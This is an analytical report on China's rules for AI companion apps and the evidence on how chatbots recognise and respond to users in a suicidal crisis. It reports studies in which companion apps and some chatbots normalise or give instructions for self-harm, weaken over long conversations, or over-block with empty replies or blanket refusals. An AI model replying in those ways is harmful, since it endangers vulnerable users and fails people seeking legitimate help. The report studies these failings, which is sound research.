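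Article 13 would still have protected him in an emergency, because the crisis duties depend on the signs a user shows and not on age. This is the best reply to 董 and 汪, and it is partly persuasive because a person's mental state can change within weeks. But Article 13 takes effect late. Minors get time limits, reality reminders and blocked characters before anything has gone wrong, while an adult with psychosis gets only the general reminders that everyone receives.

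To close this gap, 董 and 汪 proposed a risk assessment for highly immersive features, modelled on the requirement in finance that firms check whether an investment suits the customer. Users at low risk would get the ordinary safeguards, and those at some risk would get time limits, restricted features or stronger warnings. For users at high risk who have nobody to supervise them or step in, the provider could restrict or switch off the most immersive features. If a doctor's report and the provider's test disagreed, the more cautious result would apply.

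This would protect some people whom the Measures now miss, but it would require providers to ask many others intimate questions. 董 and 汪 accept that mental condition is sensitive personal information and would forbid providers to use the results for commercial profiles or individual pricing. The provider would still hold a psychiatric risk score for its customers, which is close to what the privacy critics fear. People who badly want the feature would also have a reason to lie. A less intrusive option would be to let any adult turn on minor mode's protections, such as alerts to a trusted person, without explaining why. That would help people who know they are at risk, though it would probably not have helped a man who believed his delusions.

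### The company behind the model

Many companion apps run on another company's model. 董 and 汪 call the app maker a direct provider and the model's supplier an indirect one, and object that the Measures do not distinguish between them. The difference matters for self-harm because the underlying model largely determines how a companion responds to a user in despair. A small app maker can add instructions and filters, but it may be unable to retrain the model.

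董 and 汪 propose lighter duties for suppliers. A company with no reason to expect companionship uses would mainly have to keep its training lawful and its model reasonably safe. A company that should have known about such a use and set no reasonable limits would be liable in proportion to its fault. Suppliers would also have to ban emotional manipulation in their contracts, watch for high-risk patterns in incoming requests, and warn or cut off a customer whose app is clearly dangerous.

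The proposal is sensible where the supplier runs the model on its own servers and can see the requests, though users would lose some privacy because a second company would be checking their messages for danger. It would do little about an app maker that downloads an open-weight model and runs it independently, because the supplier then sees no requests and can't cut anyone off. In either case, the app maker has to perform the crisis duties, because only it has the user's emergency contact.

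The Measures also do not protect users abroad. FDD notes that they apply to services in China's domestic market, and that Chinese companies may offer different products and safeguards elsewhere. Talkie users outside China therefore depend on local law and whatever safeguards MiniMax chooses to provide.

### Professional help and the quality of the reply

The final Measures dropped the draft's duty on professional help, so they are weaker in one respect than California's law, which requires a referral to a crisis service. At the lower level of Article 13, a Chinese provider does not have to tell users where to find help, and someone who has never looked for psychological help may not know that a hotline exists. Sofi criticised American platforms for relying on a canned reply with a hotline link, and a Chinese provider may now be able to comply with less than that.

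Dropping human takeover matters most for people with no reliable emergency contact. If the contact doesn't answer, the draft would at least have kept a member of staff in the conversation. The final text still requires "necessary" intervention, but a provider may be able to argue that an automated message with practical advice was enough.

Defenders of the final version can reply that it still puts pressure on providers through the safety assessment. Article 23 requires the assessment to cover how a service identifies extreme situations, responds to emergencies and manages interventions. Provincial CAC offices review the assessment reports every year and may inspect a provider on site. An official could ask why a large service has no trained staff or hotline number, and a small provider could explain why it chose a different arrangement. This is more flexible than a fixed duty, but the Measures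 set no minimum result, so the assessment's value depends on how demanding the official is.

The Measures also set no clinical standard for what the companion writes. "Soothing" is a risky instruction for a system that tends to agree with its user, because agreement can feel soothing while confirming the user's belief that nothing will improve. A clinical standard would have to settle, for example, whether the companion should ask directly about suicide, whether it should stay in character, and when it should stop talking and hand over to a person. The draft's preset templates, which are now optional, could have contained wording approved by psychiatrists.

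The gap may exist partly because the National Health Commission, which oversees hospitals and mental-health services, is not among the five bodies that issued the Measures. Article 4 does not name it among the supervising departments either. TC260 could fill in the details, but it specialises in cybersecurity. There is a fair argument for keeping clinical wording out of a regulation, since knowledge changes and a bad script would be hard to withdraw once every provider had to use it. That is a reason to put the wording in a standard that clinicians help to write and revise, rather than to have no standard.

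### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much privacy people should give up for safety. Others depend on facts: whether services can recognise a crisis, whether the required steps help, and whether enforcement changes what providers do.

How well systems can recognise users at risk matters to both sides. Zhao doubts that systems can reliably identify suicidal intent, and every false alarm intrudes further on users' privacy. 董 and 汪 would have systems recognise more, including vulnerability that users have not disclosed. Poor detection would weaken the case for the present duties, and it would weaken the case for risk scores even more.

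A service that recognises the danger may still respond badly. If Daum is right, some users will withdraw or get worse when another person steps in. Those who regret the loss of professional help predict that kind words and a call to a relative will often be too little. Both could be right about different users, so researchers need to assess the effects of a supportive message, a trained counsellor and a family member separately.

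The effect of enforcement is just as uncertain. Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that neither China's central oversight nor California's reliance on lawsuits had been tested at scale. Just Security reports that smaller apps kept running after the largest platforms shut down their customised characters. If users move to those apps and the apps neglect the crisis duties, the people most attached to an AI companion could be less protected than before July.

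## How well chatbots recognise a crisis and avoid harmful replies

The leading general-purpose chatbots now seldom encourage suicide outright. Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found newer models far less likely to do this than earlier ones (Axios, *Study*, 2026). The tests covered 77 model versions (Jordan News, *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*, 2026). Companion apps, the main target of the Measures, have done much worse in the tests that include them. Both kinds of service still have trouble when a user is in danger but does not say so openly.

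### Replies that encourage self-harm

The rate of harmful replies varies widely between models. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) sent 2,044 messages from public mental-health datasets to five models, three times each. A separate run of GPT-4o-mini, one of the five, then scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a protocol that psychologists helped write. When the message was about suicidal thoughts, 0.35% of GPT-5-nano's replies were harmful, compared with 0.96% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 and 6.40% for Grok 4 Fast. For messages about self-harm, the rates were higher, at 1.92% for DeepSeek and 17.51% for Grok.

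Many of Grok's replies opened with a warning but then gave the user detailed instructions. A provider that checked replies only for a warning or a hotline number would miss these.

GPT-4o-mini's scores were within one point of the human raters' about 84% of the time, while the two human raters were that close to each other 95% of the time. Differences of half a percentage point between models therefore mean little, but the gap between Grok and the rest is much larger.

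Chatbots have had some of their worst results in tests where the testers pose as children. In one test described in the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm and received harmful content 44% of the time, including a written suicide plan. According to the review, chatbots have since become much better at answering young users who say directly that they want to die.

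### Companion apps and role-play

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion apps and general chatbots under the same conditions. The team, from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, had a language model play six invented people, including a teenage boy and an elderly widow. The person was thinking about suicide in half of the 960 conversations and had a suicide plan in the other half. Each conversation ran for 20 turns, in a Singaporean setting whose languages include Mandarin. GPT-5.4 then checked the replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour.

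| Service | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The nine behaviours include milder failings such as brushing a worry aside, so these rates do not show how often chatbots encouraged suicide. Three of the behaviours come close to what Article 8(2) bans: glorifying or normalising self-harm, moving the user towards it, and giving instructions. At least one of the three appeared in 170 of the 240 conversations (70.8%) between a companion app and a user with a plan. Six experts reviewed the definitions, but GPT-5.4 alone applied them to the transcripts. Even if it misclassified half of those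 170 conversations, more than a third of the 240 would contain at least one of the three behaviours.

All three Character.AI characters ran on the same model. The friendly one did almost as badly as the bully, and the one presented as a therapist did worst, so a provider can't make a service safe merely by removing its cruel characters. Liao and colleagues could not determine whether the fault lay in training, instructions or product design. They also did not test the model without a character, so their results don't isolate the effect of role-play.

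The same researchers found Grok, a general chatbot, about as harmful as Replika. Regulators therefore cannot assume that a general chatbot will reply safely to the occasional user who confides in it, even if they exempt it from the Measures because it offers no continuing emotional interaction.

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 companion and 10 general chatbots and found that the companions responded appropriately less often. One investigator posed as an adolescent and raised suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use in separate conversations, 75 in all. Two paediatricians, who did not know which chatbot had written each response, rated 22.2% of the companions' responses as fully appropriate, compared with 83.3% of the general chatbots' responses. Companions recognised that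 the adolescent needed further care in 40% of conversations, and general chatbots did so in 90%.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) examined 1,674 dialogues between invented users and Replika. The app often mirrored or normalised what users disclosed about self-harm instead of steering them away from it.

The results for Character.AI and Replika, which are American products, make similar failures plausible in Chinese apps such as Xingye and Maoxiang. They cannot be used to estimate how often those failures occur, especially now that the content ban applies to the Chinese apps.

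### Long conversations

There is some evidence that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models, including some from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, on 718 English conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages and decided what a good reply to each conversation should contain. Three language models graded the replies, and they agreed with the clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

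On average, models met 74.2% of the weighted criteria when the user sent a single message and 68.5% when the user sent several, nearly always three. Rein and colleagues caution that the longer conversations may simply have been harder. In a separate exercise, testers tried to draw bad replies from one Gemini model in conversations of about 40 exchanges, and 18 of the 20 transcripts contained a violation. Most users in distress are not trying to provoke bad replies, so violations could be far less common in their conversations.

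OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to stop ChatGPT's safeguards from breaking down in long conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it later claimed more than 95% reliability on long conversations chosen because the model was likely to fail in them. OpenAI set that test and defined success itself. In May 2026 the Seattle firm Mpathic, whose clinicians led a test of six major models, still found problems when risk emerged over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

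### Danger the user does not spell out

The best Chinese evidence on detection comes from a telephone helpline in Hangzhou. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection* (2025), Deng, Rao and colleagues gave transcripts of 540 calls to 64 models, including versions of Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek. They compared the models' answers with the assessments helpline staff had recorded after each call. Two trained operators also judged the transcripts without hearing the calls.

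The team used the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. In detecting suicidal thoughts, the best model, a version of Doubao, scored 0.880 and the operators 0.910. In deciding whether a call was high-risk, Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 0.907 and the operators 0.897. Models and operators did worse at telling whether the caller was depressed, scoring 0.709 and 0.729, perhaps because a transcript leaves out the caller's voice.

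By 2025, software could read a transcript of a crisis call about as well as a trained person. But the callers had rung a helpline, usually to describe their troubles, and the average call lasted 33 minutes. A companion app user may make only one odd remark in a week of chat about games. Li, Yang and colleagues point out in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* that people often express suicidal thoughts in subtle or conflicted ways in private, whereas most existing datasets come from public forums where people ask for help.

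Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues reported that all five models they tested handled indirect or ambiguous signals of a crisis poorly. Transluce found that most models were too willing to help with a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide better, but rated the risk of teenagers using them for mental-health support as unacceptable.

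Experts also disagree about where a crisis begins. In Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' study, when one human annotator labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it no crisis about half the time. The lower trigger in Article 13, "extreme emotion", is undefined and covers similar messages. This makes it hard to detect consistently, because a provider can't train a detector to be more consistent than the labels it learns from.

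Good training data can help a lot, though. Deng, Rao and colleagues trained a very small Qwen model on 520 other helpline calls, and its score for recognising depression rose from 0.607 to 0.805, above the operators' score. A small provider could afford to run such a model, but it would need to get comparable data under the consent rule in Article 16.

### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

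A model can recognise a crisis and still respond poorly. In *DistressBench*, the median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis but only 46.0% of those for de-escalating it. In 35.3% of the conversations where models met every recognition criterion, they still missed at least one recommended step towards getting help.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, though often an incomplete or generic one, so the second figure is less bad than it sounds. Most of the conversations would probably meet Article 13's requirement to encourage users to seek help. The low score for de-escalation is more troubling, because the article also requires content that calms the user.

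Chinese models vary widely in how well they respond to users in crisis. For *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 608 real Chinese messages about suicide, self-harm and despair, and had GPT-4o score chatbots' replies out of 5. DeepSeek averaged 3.86 and GPT-4o itself 3.25. SoulChat and EmoLLM, two models specially trained for counselling, averaged about 1.25.

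EmoLLM's replies averaged 44 Chinese characters and never suggested outside help. Without further safeguards, it would fail the lower level of Article 13, however gentle it sounded. GPT-4o marked the replies more generously than the human experts did, so harsh marking does not explain the low scores. The test covered only single replies from models that are now old, but it shows that a model trained to sound like a counsellor can still leave out the suggestion to seek outside help that the Measures require.

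Companion apps have a similar gap. Liao and colleagues found that they often listened without judging but rarely referred users to crisis help. Their coverage was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for general chatbots. Character.AI's replies also matched the seriousness of the danger less often once the user had a plan. The share of conversations that passed this test fell from 62–88% to 17–28%, depending on the character.

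### Refusals and silence

There is much less evidence on over-blocking. *Between Help and Harm* included 1,231 messages that involved no crisis, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout both averaged 4.96 out of 5 for their replies to these. Widespread refusal would have lowered those averages. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), another mental-health test, gives its top mark for a non-crisis message only if the reply does not overreact or assume a crisis. But a harmless message about work stress is easier to answer than one about a brother's suicide, and the two models' averages do not show how they treat bereaved people or users asking about prevention.

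In *DistressBench*, models as a group did not resort to blanket refusal, even when the user stated an intention to do harm. One service, however, returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those where the user was becoming agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues attribute this to a safety filter that targeted the wrong signal. A regulator that counted only harmful replies would have recorded these empty responses as successes.

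Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as the user gave more signs of suicide risk. Good clinical practice is the opposite, and the team warns that the user may feel dismissed or abandoned. They suggest that other models may behave the same way, but this result covers only one model.

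When a user requests a farewell letter, it is better for the companion to ask what the letter is for than to refuse. Asking helps a suicidal user more than a refusal does, and a novelist only has to answer one question. Blocking every such request would prevent the replies that worried Transluce, but it would also block novelists.

### Why most alarms may be false

A crisis detector's sensitivity is the share of people in crisis whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity misses one in ten people in crisis and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others. The share of flagged people who are actually in crisis also depends on how common crises are.

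In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company said these initial estimates might change substantially, because small differences in measurement can have a large effect on figures for such rare events.

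Among a million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. With the error rates above, which are only illustrative, the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%.

Reducing the share of wrongly flagged users makes a big difference:

| Other users wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
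|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | about 999 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 1,350 | about 100 | 93% |

In every row, the detector misses 150 people in crisis.

The Hangzhou scores look less reassuring in this light because the researchers deliberately used a set of calls in which half were high-risk. If QwQ-32B's two kinds of error were balanced, its score of 0.907 would mean that it caught about 91% of high-risk calls and wrongly flagged about 9% of the rest. At those error rates, fewer than 2% of flagged users would actually be high-risk if such users were as common as in OpenAI's figures. A real app should do better, since most of its users are easier to distinguish from people in crisis than other helpline callers are.

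Companion apps may also have a larger share of users in crisis than ChatGPT does, if distressed people are more likely to seek them out. If that share were 1%, nearly half of the alarms would be correct even if the system wrongly flagged 1% of other users. But companion users send a lot of messages, and each one is another chance for a mistake. For someone who sends 200 messages a week, keeping the weekly risk of a false alarm to 1% means wrongly flagging only about one message in 20,000.

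### A different threshold for each trigger

A false alarm does little harm at the lower level of Article 13. If the provider sends a calming message to 9,985 people who are not in crisis, most lose a few seconds. Some will find it irritating or alarming, particularly if the same text keeps appearing, but a short question about how they are feeling would be hard to object to. A provider can therefore set a low threshold and accept many false alarms to miss fewer people who are in crisis.

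At the higher level, the same error rates would mean more than seven mistaken calls to relatives for every justified one. Each mistaken call could frighten a family and reveal that the user has an AI companion. The provider needs much stronger evidence before calling, and the word "clearly" in the higher trigger allows for this.

Raising the threshold alone would miss more people in real danger, so a second check is usually better. If staff reviewed all 11,335 alarms and confirmed 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, they would then make 1,215 justified calls and about 499 mistaken ones, so 71% of the calls would be justified. They would also dismiss 135 people in danger, in addition to the 150 the software missed. At ten minutes per alarm, the work would take about 47 full-time staff.

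When signs of a crisis are unclear, a companion chatbot can ask the user directly whether they are thinking about suicide, and the answer may show whether the higher level applies. Current models do not reliably do this. In tests by Cai and colleagues, GPT-4o explored the user's concerns in only 19% of replies and DeepSeek in 54%.

### What simulated users cannot show

Most of these results come from simulated users. Simulation lets researchers compare services on the same crisis without endangering anyone, but it is a poor way to estimate how often harm occurs. The user's messages in *DistressBench* were fixed in advance, so the user could not become angrier, change the subject or close the app in response to a bad reply. Its criteria are also based on American crisis services.

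*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 adults who talked to role-play companions for a week and then stopped for a week. The timing and duration of risky content varied more among participants who began the study with more depression, loneliness or anxiety. Some participants felt better while using the companion but more depressed afterwards, which a test of single conversations would miss. The study excluded people with serious mental-health conditions, so it cannot show what happens to the users for whom Article 13 matters most.

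Surveys reach more people but rely on their memory and interpretation. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is far above the rate of harmful replies for most models in *Between Help and Harm*. The two figures can both be right because a teenager may have had hundreds of conversations with several apps. However, nobody can check what the chatbots wrote without transcripts.

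Even providers, who hold the transcripts, would struggle to count the crises they miss. The illustrative detector above misses 150 people among the nearly 989,000 users it does not flag. Clinicians checking a random sample of these users would have to read the conversations of about 6,600 people, on average, to find one who was missed.

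## Whether the required responses help people in crisis

Suicides and suicide attempts are rare enough that a trial needs a very large number of people to detect a change in them. Most researchers therefore measure something that comes earlier, such as whether a person rang a crisis line or felt calmer afterwards. These results are useful, but a response can improve them without preventing any suicides or attempts.

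### Soothing words

The evidence on soothing content comes mainly from users' own accounts. In *A minefield of AI mindfulness* (Yao, 2025), a 27-year-old woman from Nanning said that when she types furiously at a chatbot, its steady replies calm her within minutes. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. Some of them may well be right, but the survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died.

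Trials of therapy chatbots tend to measure slower changes. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to assessment alone, and measured depression, anxiety and well-being. Even a clear improvement in such a trial would provide little evidence about how to respond to someone who may harm themselves that night.

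### Encouraging the user to seek help

Many people who receive a referral don't follow it. The best trial took place on Koko, an app where users post about their troubles and support one another. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, studied 1,580 users whose posts the app's software and moderators had flagged as signs of a possible crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The app asked half how likely they were to use the list, and only 21.8% answered "very likely".

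The rest of that half could choose their reasons for hesitating from a menu and read a short reply to each one. More than half of these users said they just wanted to chat, and 42.5% did not want anyone to call the police. The app's reply to the concern about police was that crisis lines send out emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

Several hours later, 48.9% of the group that received this extra help said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, though. Counting everyone who didn't answer as not having used a service lowers the figures to 20.5% and 16.1%. The outcome was also self-reported, and Morris co-founded Koko. Still, because the app assigned users at random, this is fairly good evidence that a chat service can persuade a few more people to seek help by asking what stops them.

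A Dutch trial was less encouraging. The national suicide prevention helpline offers an anonymous self-test on its website. About 70% of those who take it report severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) compared a message tailored to reluctant visitors' reasons for not calling with the standard advice. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored-message group and 35.7% of the standard-advice group then used a direct link to the helpline, which is no real difference. The tailored message did make people say they were more likely to contact the helpline later.

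In both groups, far more than the usual 10% of people used the link. One possible reason is that people who volunteer for a study and finish it are more willing to seek help. Another is that the last screen offered a simple choice between leaving and contacting the helpline. In a companion app, a button that starts the call may matter more than well-written text about calling.

People in the greatest danger may be the least likely to accept an offer of help. *Using Google Search Ads to Promote Lethal Means Safety in Military Veterans* reports that 3–6% of people who saw earlier suicide prevention ads on Google clicked on them, and that people who searched for phrases like "I want to die" clicked less often than those who searched for phrases about loneliness. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None had used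 a crisis line the chatbot suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. The review found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend.

A refusal is therefore a likely reply to the encouragement that Article 13 requires, but the article doesn't specify what the companion should do next. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how 17 chatbots respond to such refusals, using 2,550 scripted English conversations. Every chatbot recommended outside help when the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, nearly always in its first reply. The scripted user then kept declining until the chatbot stopped recommending help or the user had declined ten times.

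Eight of the 17 models stopped urging the user to seek help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max urged the user to seek help in 80.7% of its replies to refusals, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 19.2%. When the user changed the subject to medieval history, Qwen brought up the referral again in 66% of conversations and DeepSeek in 1.3%.

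Chatbots that were quicker to stop urging the user to seek help were also more likely to offer themselves as the user's support, a role that a companion app's character may be designed to play. But repeating the same advice is not clearly better. Asking users what was keeping them from seeking help worked on Koko, yet only 2% of the replies that urged the user to seek help asked this. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without a companion character and with a user who never explained a refusal, so the results may not apply to Chinese apps.

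### Asking about suicide directly

The Measures do not require a companion to ask whether the user is thinking about suicide. Clinicians routinely ask patients this, because patients often don't raise it themselves. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* notes that some patients disclose only part of what they are thinking and others try to hide a decision already made.

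Many professionals fear that asking someone about suicide could plant the idea. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies of people who had answered questions about suicide or seen related material in research. Their suicidal thoughts fell slightly afterwards, but this could have happened anyway, since people who feel very bad one day often feel somewhat better later. The studies with a comparison group are more informative, and National Elf Service's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help* reports their results separately. In seven samples with 7,398 participants, exposure to the subject made no difference to suicidal thoughts. In four samples with 5,261 participants, those exposed to it were less likely to report a suicide attempt later.

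In a more cautious review, Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues combined eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide or self-harm with people who weren't. They found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-harm or distress, but want more good trials before ruling out harm.

The claim that adolescents benefit twice as much as adults rests on a single sample of 89. A school trial by Gould and colleagues is better evidence for adolescents. According to *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents*, pupils asked about suicide in the trial were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than other pupils, and those already at high risk were less distressed than similar pupils who had not been asked.

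The fear that the question gives people the idea therefore has little support. But in these studies the question came from a person or a questionnaire, under the supervision of an ethics committee and probably with help at hand. Whether the result holds when an AI companion asks late at night depends a good deal on how it responds to the answer. Asking is at least technically easy now, since 72.6% of the first replies in Nepal and colleagues' test included a question about the user's safety.

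### Bringing in a trained person

The best evidence that talking to a trained person helps comes from crisis lines. It would be unethical to leave randomly chosen suicidal callers unanswered, so researchers use other comparisons, such as between counsellors with different training. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers 24 studies, including an American one in which Gould and colleagues monitored 1,507 calls while call centres introduced a suicide intervention course in stages. By the end of the call, people who spoke to counsellors who had taken the course seemed less suicidal and more hopeful than those who spoke to other counsellors. This supports using trained staff rather than customer-service staff without such training.

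A helpful call does not always lead to further care. In another of the 24 studies, which covered 376 callers, 44% of those the line referred to mental-health care went on to use it. Money and health insurance were among the obstacles, so the share might be different in China.

Some callers also want to talk to a person for reasons that have little to do with skill. Zhang Su, a hotline counsellor quoted by Yao, asked a frequent caller who praised his AI confidant why he still called the hotline. The caller said the AI wasn't the same, and that he sometimes needed a real person to listen.

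The final Measures dropped the requirement for human takeover, but a provider may still bring in a person. An American company describes doing this in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026). When users of its well-being chatbot, Sona, may be suicidal, clinicians telephone them. Participants answered a depression questionnaire with one item about suicidal thoughts, and any answer above zero on that item triggered an alert. In the second of two groups, software also checked each finished conversation for signs of risk.

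| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants screened | 624 | 650 |
| Participants with an alert | 81 | 172 |
| Average time from alert to first attempt at contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Participants reached | 31% | 42% |

The clinicians were quick, but most people didn't respond. The company added text messages for the second group, and 28 of the 98 successful contacts in that group came from texts. Of the people in the first group whom nobody reached, 86% later talked to the chatbot again, so a message inside the conversation might have reached some of them when a call from an unknown number did not.

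Only one of the 71 risk assessments completed in the second group found someone with suicidal thoughts at that moment. The questionnaire uses broad criteria, and the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that the calls prevented anything. It does show what a transfer from software to a person needs. Staff have to be on duty when people are in trouble, but 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend, when no clinicians were working. Staff also have to use a channel the user will answer. Users need to know beforehand that a clinician might call. Sona had told them this, but several interviewees were still surprised, and one suggested a separate page at sign-up instead of a line in the terms of service.

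A direct connection avoids missed calls and could spare users from telling their story again. At one hospital that answers China's mental-health line, an operator who needs help can already have a doctor added to the call while the caller stays on the line, China Daily reports. A companion app could connect a user to a counsellor in the same way and, if the user agrees, give the counsellor a short summary of the danger.

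### What the 12356 line can handle

The obvious place to send users is 12356, a network of local services sharing one number, which the National Health Commission launched at the start of 2025. According to China Daily's *12356 set as hotline for distress calls* (2024), each city-level region must have at least one line, with at least two operators for at least 18 hours a day. China has about 330 such regions, so the minimum is about 660 operators for 1.4 billion people. Many places exceed this. The hospital with the three-way calls has 22 psychotherapists answering around the clock, and China Daily describes another with about 60 trained specialists. But in a region that provides only the required 18 hours, a user who calls during the other six could get no answer.

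China Daily (2025) reports that the line had taken more than 500,000 calls by July 2025, or about 2,500 a day if the count starts with the launch in January. Companion apps could add noticeably to this. If 0.15% of the 70.3 million users of AI social apps showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, and 5% of them called, the line would receive about 5,300 more calls a week, or 750 a day. That would raise the 2025 volume by nearly a third, though both assumptions are rough. The actual increase could be larger, because the lower level of Article 13 covers every kind of extreme emotion.

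A provider that relies on the 12356 hotline should know how often someone answers. In the United States, the health research organisation KFF tracks this for the national 988 line. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* reports that 26 states answered at least 90% of their calls within the state in May 2026.

A phone number may also be a poor fit for app users. On Koko, where most users are young, about three times as many people reported using a text service as reported using a suicide hotline. Someone who chose to type to an AI companion may not want to speak aloud, particularly in a shared flat or dormitory.

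### The "tree hole" volunteers

Chinese volunteers have tried contacting people in danger instead of waiting for them to call. In Chinese internet slang, a "tree hole" is a place to leave secrets. One example is the comments under the last post of a young woman who died by suicide in 2012, where strangers still write about their own despair. Huang Zhisheng, an AI researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, built software that scans such comments on the social network Weibo and grades the danger from one to ten. Volunteers then write to the commenter, look for friends or relatives and, in the most urgent cases, call the police. The BBC reported in 2019 that about 600 volunteers believed they had saved nearly 700 people in 18 months.

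These reports make it plausible that strangers can find someone from a few public messages and get help to them in time. The number of lives saved is much less certain, because many people who announce a suicide do not go through with it, and nobody knows what those 700 would have done without the volunteers. The volunteers also know more about the people they reached than about those who never replied. Their experience carries over only partly to companion apps, because Weibo posts are public, while people using a companion app have good reason to think their conversations are private.

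### Involving family and other contacts

An American trial offers encouraging evidence for involving people the patient knows, provided that someone prepares them. King and colleagues (2019) followed up the trial's 448 adolescents, who had been in hospital because they were suicidal. All received the usual treatment, and half also named several adults they trusted. The researchers taught these adults about the young person's condition and supported them with weekly calls for three months. Over the next 11 to 14 years, two young people in this group died, from any cause, compared with 13 in the group that received only the usual treatment. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few deaths, but few trials in this field have found any difference in deaths.

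A safety plan involves other people less. The patient and a clinician write down the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the home safer. Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients at American veterans' emergency departments. Where staff made such plans and followed up by telephone, 3% of patients showed suicidal behaviour in the next six months, compared with 5.3% at hospitals that gave the usual care. The study did not assign hospitals at random, and the follow-up calls may explain part of the difference. The quality of a plan also depends heavily on the training of whoever helps to write it (Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026, *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*).

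Unlike an AI companion, a relative can sit with the user through the night, remove dangerous items from the home and drive the user to a hospital. But the adults in King's trial had agreed to help and knew what to expect, whereas Article 12 lets a user give the number of someone who has never heard of the app. A frightened relative who gets an automated text at midnight might support the user well or might shout at them.

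The emergency contact might also not answer. Only one of Sona's users in the study had current suicidal thoughts, and the clinician could not reach the emergency contact that user had named. She asked the county crisis service to check on the user instead, and the police went to the user's door. The user denied any intention to die, and the crisis service followed up later. The response depended on asking a crisis service to check on the user, which Article 13 does not mention.

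### Fear of being found out

The duty to contact someone could lead fewer users to tell providers about a crisis. Adolescents avoid in-person care partly because they fear that seeking help will automatically involve their caregivers, according to Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026). The reluctant Koko users who didn't want the police called had a similar worry even though Koko was anonymous, whereas a Chinese companion app has the user's registration details and a relative's number.

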